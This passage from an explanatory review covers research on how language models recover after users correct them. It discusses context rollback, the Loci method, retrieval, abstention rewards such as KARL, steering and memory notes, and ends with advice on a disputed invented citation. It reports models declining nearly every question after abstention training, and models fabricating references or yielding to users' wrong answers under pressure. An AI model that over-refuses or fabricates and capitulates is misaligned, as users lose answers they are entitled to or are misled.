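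These figures give a repair rate of 51% and a loss rate of 15%. By the same break-even calculation as for "Are you sure?", replacing the replies improves results only if a model succeeds less than about 78% of the time. These models had succeeded 69% of the time. Results also varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 13 points on programming, perhaps because later programming requests build on code the model has already written. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 15 points.

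Some failures would have disappeared if the models had tried again, so Li and colleagues compared replacing the earlier replies with a plain second attempt. For Qwen3-14B, on 40 conversations that had gone badly, replacing the replies scored 36 points higher. *The Cost of Conversation* also found that deleting earlier replies improved all six of its video models' scores by 2.4 to 12.1 points. Restating the request in the last message also helped, so the old replies were only part of the problem.

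### Finding the reply to remove

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But on average, replacing a reply helped for only 32% of the replies in a conversation, while 58% made no difference and 11% had been helping. How close a reply was to the final request did not predict whether replacing it would help, so deleting the latest reply is not a reliable rule.

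*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduces a method called Loci for finding the faulty step. Loci keeps a list of what the user might mean and records what the model has concluded from each exchange. When the user rejects the result, Loci calculates how likely each conclusion is to be wrong.

Suppose a model is trying to guess whether a user is thinking of an eagle, a penguin, an ostrich or a bat. It has concluded that the animal is a bird and can fly, so it guesses "eagle", and the user says no. If the other three animals are equally likely, two of them contradict "can fly" and one contradicts "is a bird". The probability of error is therefore 2/3 for "can fly" and 1/3 for "is a bird". In general, the score for conclusion *i* is

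*c*ᵢ = the sum of *b*(*x*) over every possibility *x* that conclusion *i* rules out,

where *b*(*x*) is the current probability of *x*. Loci deletes the most suspect conclusion if its score is high, asks the user about it if the score is middling, and leaves it alone if the score is low.

The researchers tested Loci in guessing games where Llama 3.1 8B asked the questions and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, Loci needed 8.1 more exchanges on average to reach the right answer. Checking the model's conclusions from latest to earliest took 20.2, and restarting took 41.8. Loci also worked better than asking Llama to find its own mistake, needing 41% fewer exchanges when both methods checked every suspected mistake with the user.

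This study tests recovery after a user objects, which most other studies don't, but the errors were misunderstandings. The user always knew the right answer and could confirm or reject each conclusion. Someone who disputes a citation may not know the right one, and nobody can list every paper the citation might refer to.

Finding a false statement without help from the user is harder. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in factual passages and asked 14 models to find them. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 84% at judging whether a passage contained an error, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. Nearly all the models were considerably worse at locating and correcting the false words. Reasoning and web search helped only partly. Software that deletes whatever a model suspects could therefore remove true statements and leave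 fabrications in place.

### Supplying the missing fact

When a model's weights do not contain a fact, the model has to get it from another source. Tran showed that small models usually accept an answer from the user, but users often ask because they don't know the answer, so search is the more realistic remedy.

In Tran's test, the top sentence from a keyword search contained the answer for only 111 of 441 persistent errors. The models repaired 90 of those 111, but only 20 of the other 330. With search, they therefore repaired about a quarter of all the errors. The higher rates of 67% to 76% came from tests with sentences that Tran had picked because they contained the answer.

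Irrelevant results also did harm. When Tran showed the models a sentence without the answer, they failed on 22% to 70% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Letting through only text that contained the right answer reduced this harm, but that requires having the right answer already. A filter that instead checked for the model's own answer repaired just 2% to 12% of errors, presumably because it blocked evidence that contradicted that answer.

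Adding good evidence can work without deleting anything from the context. Shnaidman left all the pressure in place and added a block of trusted evidence. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 37% when the user only asked the model to ignore the pressure, and the share of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong answer fell from 41% to 4%. The evidence came from the answer key, so these results are what a perfect search could achieve.

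Search also doesn't stop a model from guessing when the results are poor. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four sets of factual questions with and without retrieved documents. The documents raised Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from 32% to 38%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 53% to 54%, because it declined fewer questions. Qwen2.5-7B benefited more, and its wrong answers fell from 61% to 47%.

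A model that finds a real source may still misreport it, and Sun, Bai and Dredze's results suggest that this is more likely when the source contradicts what the model has learned. Search therefore makes a claim easier to check, but someone still has to read the passage.

### Making abstention available

The simplest way to discourage guessing is to tell the model that it may decline to answer, but in Tran's test this also suppressed most of the right answers. Changing which replies are rewarded in training can make the model more selective about when it declines.

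In the usual method, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Each answer's advantage is

*A* = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a model answers a question twice, once wrongly and once with "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, the two replies score the same, so training favors neither. If "I don't know" earns 0, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives abstaining an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer an advantage of −1, so training makes abstention more likely. Wei and colleagues used this three-level reward.

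Rewarding abstention can make a model abstain too often. Early in training, a model often produces several wrong answers and a few abstentions but no right answer, so abstaining keeps earning the higher reward. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that some models ended up declining to answer nearly every question. They therefore rewarded "I don't know" only when none of the model's attempts at that question was right. If any attempt was right, abstaining received the same penalty as an error. They also began with a stage of training that put more weight on finding right answers.

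The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Rewards only right answers | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL gives more right answers and far fewer wrong ones than the untrained model. A model rewarded only for right answers got 56.3% right, 13.6 points more than KARL, but it also gave 27 points more wrong answers. Under the scoring rule from earlier, KARL is the better of these two if the penalty for an error is more than half the credit for a right answer. The more cautious three-level reward becomes the better choice when the penalty is more than 1.5 times the credit.

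Other studies also found that the effect depends on the size of the reward and on the model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for abstaining made one small model decline every medical multiple-choice question. With the same reward, Qwen3-4B declined 41% of the questions and answered 10.3% wrong, compared with 32.5% wrong at a lower reward. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models so rarely wrote "I don't know" that there were almost no abstentions to reward. This limits its use against invented citations, since requests for references are open-ended.

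*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave "I don't know" the same reward as a right answer. Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of one set of factual questions and 27.5% of a set of difficult science questions, even though declining every question would have earned as much reward as answering them all correctly. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The researchers think it kept answering when it was confident because this required the smallest change in its behaviour.

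These were small open models, and the tests scored only their first answers. When a user rejects a citation and asks for another, the model's context also includes the failed answer and the request to replace it. Training might carry over to that situation, but these results do not show that it does.

### Changing the model's activity or weights

Researchers can also steer the model, which means changing its internal signals while it writes. Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma's "unknown" feature, and Gao, Chen and colleagues steered H-Neurons. Both interventions can also interfere with the model's use of facts it knows.

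Choosing which signal to change is also difficult. Tran describes a 2026 experiment by Kumaran in which steering the signal behind Gemma's stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. Tran also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that this signal was nearly unrelated to the one that best predicted whether an answer was right. Steering a model to express less confidence could therefore make it abstain more without making it better at choosing when to abstain. Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. None of these experiments tested steering after a correction.

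Training on examples of corrections, as Tsui did with a small Llama model, addresses a different cause, the lack of such examples in the original data. Developers can also collect examples from users. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (Zhang, 2025) describes a chatbot that estimates the user's satisfaction and asks for feedback at suitable moments. The developers later train it on the corrections it collects. The user who gave the correction does not benefit immediately, because the weights do not change until the next round of training.

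Users' corrections can be false, so the training examples need to include both true and false corrections. Otherwise the model may learn to accept every correction.

For a single user, a quicker option is to save the correction as a note for later conversations, but this works only if the software connects the correction with the right note. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, with a story about an employee called Alice who was promoted to administrator and then lost the role. Both products recorded the reversal when the conversation included it. Otherwise they kept a note stating as fact that Alice was an administrator, and the model that later used the notes acted on it.

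A fabrication could persist in the same way. If a memory product saves an invented reference and the user discovers the error outside the conversation where it was saved, the note will remain. The user has to correct the model in that conversation or delete the note.

Model editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. In principle, this is the most direct remedy for an error that returns in every new chat. But the person making the edit has to know the right answer, and facts that depend on it may also need to change, such as the interval before the Montreal Convention took effect. An invented paper is harder to correct because no correct version exists to replace it.

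### What to do about a disputed citation

Suppose a user asks for research on shift work and memory, and the model cites a 2014 paper called "Night Shifts and Recall in Hospital Porters" (invented for this example). The user searches a library catalogue and can't find the paper. The table lists possible next steps.

| Next step | Cause it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "Are you sure?" | None directly, though it may prompt a check | The model vouches for the paper |
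| Write "That paper does not exist. Give me another." | None, although it rules out one answer | The model invents another title |
| Edit the original question, or start a new chat | The false title in the context | The weights produce the same title or a new one |
| Add "If you know of no such study, say so." | The tendency to guess | The model also withholds real papers |
| Have the model search a library database | The missing fact | The search finds nothing useful, or the model misreports a real paper |
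| Save a note that the paper does not exist | The loss of the correction between chats | The model invents a different paper next time |

The most natural response, asking for another paper, combines a denial with a request that calls for a title, and it leaves the first invention in the context. It is better to start a new chat, ask the model to search for studies on shift work and memory, and tell it that finding none is acceptable. The user should leave out the invented title, since repeating it would put it back in the context. If the model finds a paper, the user should open it and check that it supports the claim.

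Searching also protects against mistaken corrections. A user may insist that a paper doesn't exist because the catalogue is incomplete or because the model got one word of a real title wrong. If the model accepts the correction without searching, it could abandon a useful source that a search might have found.

If a long draft in the conversation makes starting a new chat impractical, the user can, in many chat products, edit an earlier message and continue from there. This removes the replies that followed. The user can copy any useful ones into the edited message but should leave out the citation and anything that depends on it. Lin and colleagues' rollback and two-phase tests followed a similar principle.

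The evidence for this sequence comes from separate experiments, mostly on trivia and multiple-choice questions. None tested the whole sequence on invented citations.

### Whether the clinical findings predicted any of this

Baddeley and Wilson's work on errorless learning comes closest to a prediction, suggesting that preventing a wrong guess should work better than correcting it afterwards. Consistent with this, Jeripity Venkata's models adopted a supplied answer more readily before giving their own than afterwards. Shnaidman's finding that retracting a false claim rarely undid its effect also fits.

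The explanations differ, though, because a model still has the correction in its context. Software can also delete a model's guess after the fact, which a therapist cannot do with a patient's. And errorless learning does not explain why the models Tran studied still gave wrong answers in a new chat, where no earlier guess was left to interfere.

In the treatment trial in Granada, therapists showed patients the original material and did not just contradict them. A model can also be expected to do better with the answer in front of it, but that is predictable without a theory of confabulation. A more useful comparison is what replaced the false answers. In the treated patients, right answers replaced almost all the lost confabulations. With KARL, wrong answers fell by 39 percentage points compared with the untrained model, but "I don't know" rose by 35 points and right answers by only 4.

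So the model mostly learned to stop guessing. One likely reason for the difference is that the patients had just studied the material, whereas the model could rely only on its training. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama with retrieved documents, the results on one set of questions moved partway towards the patients' pattern. Wrong answers fell by 24 points, right answers rose by 8 and abstentions by 16.
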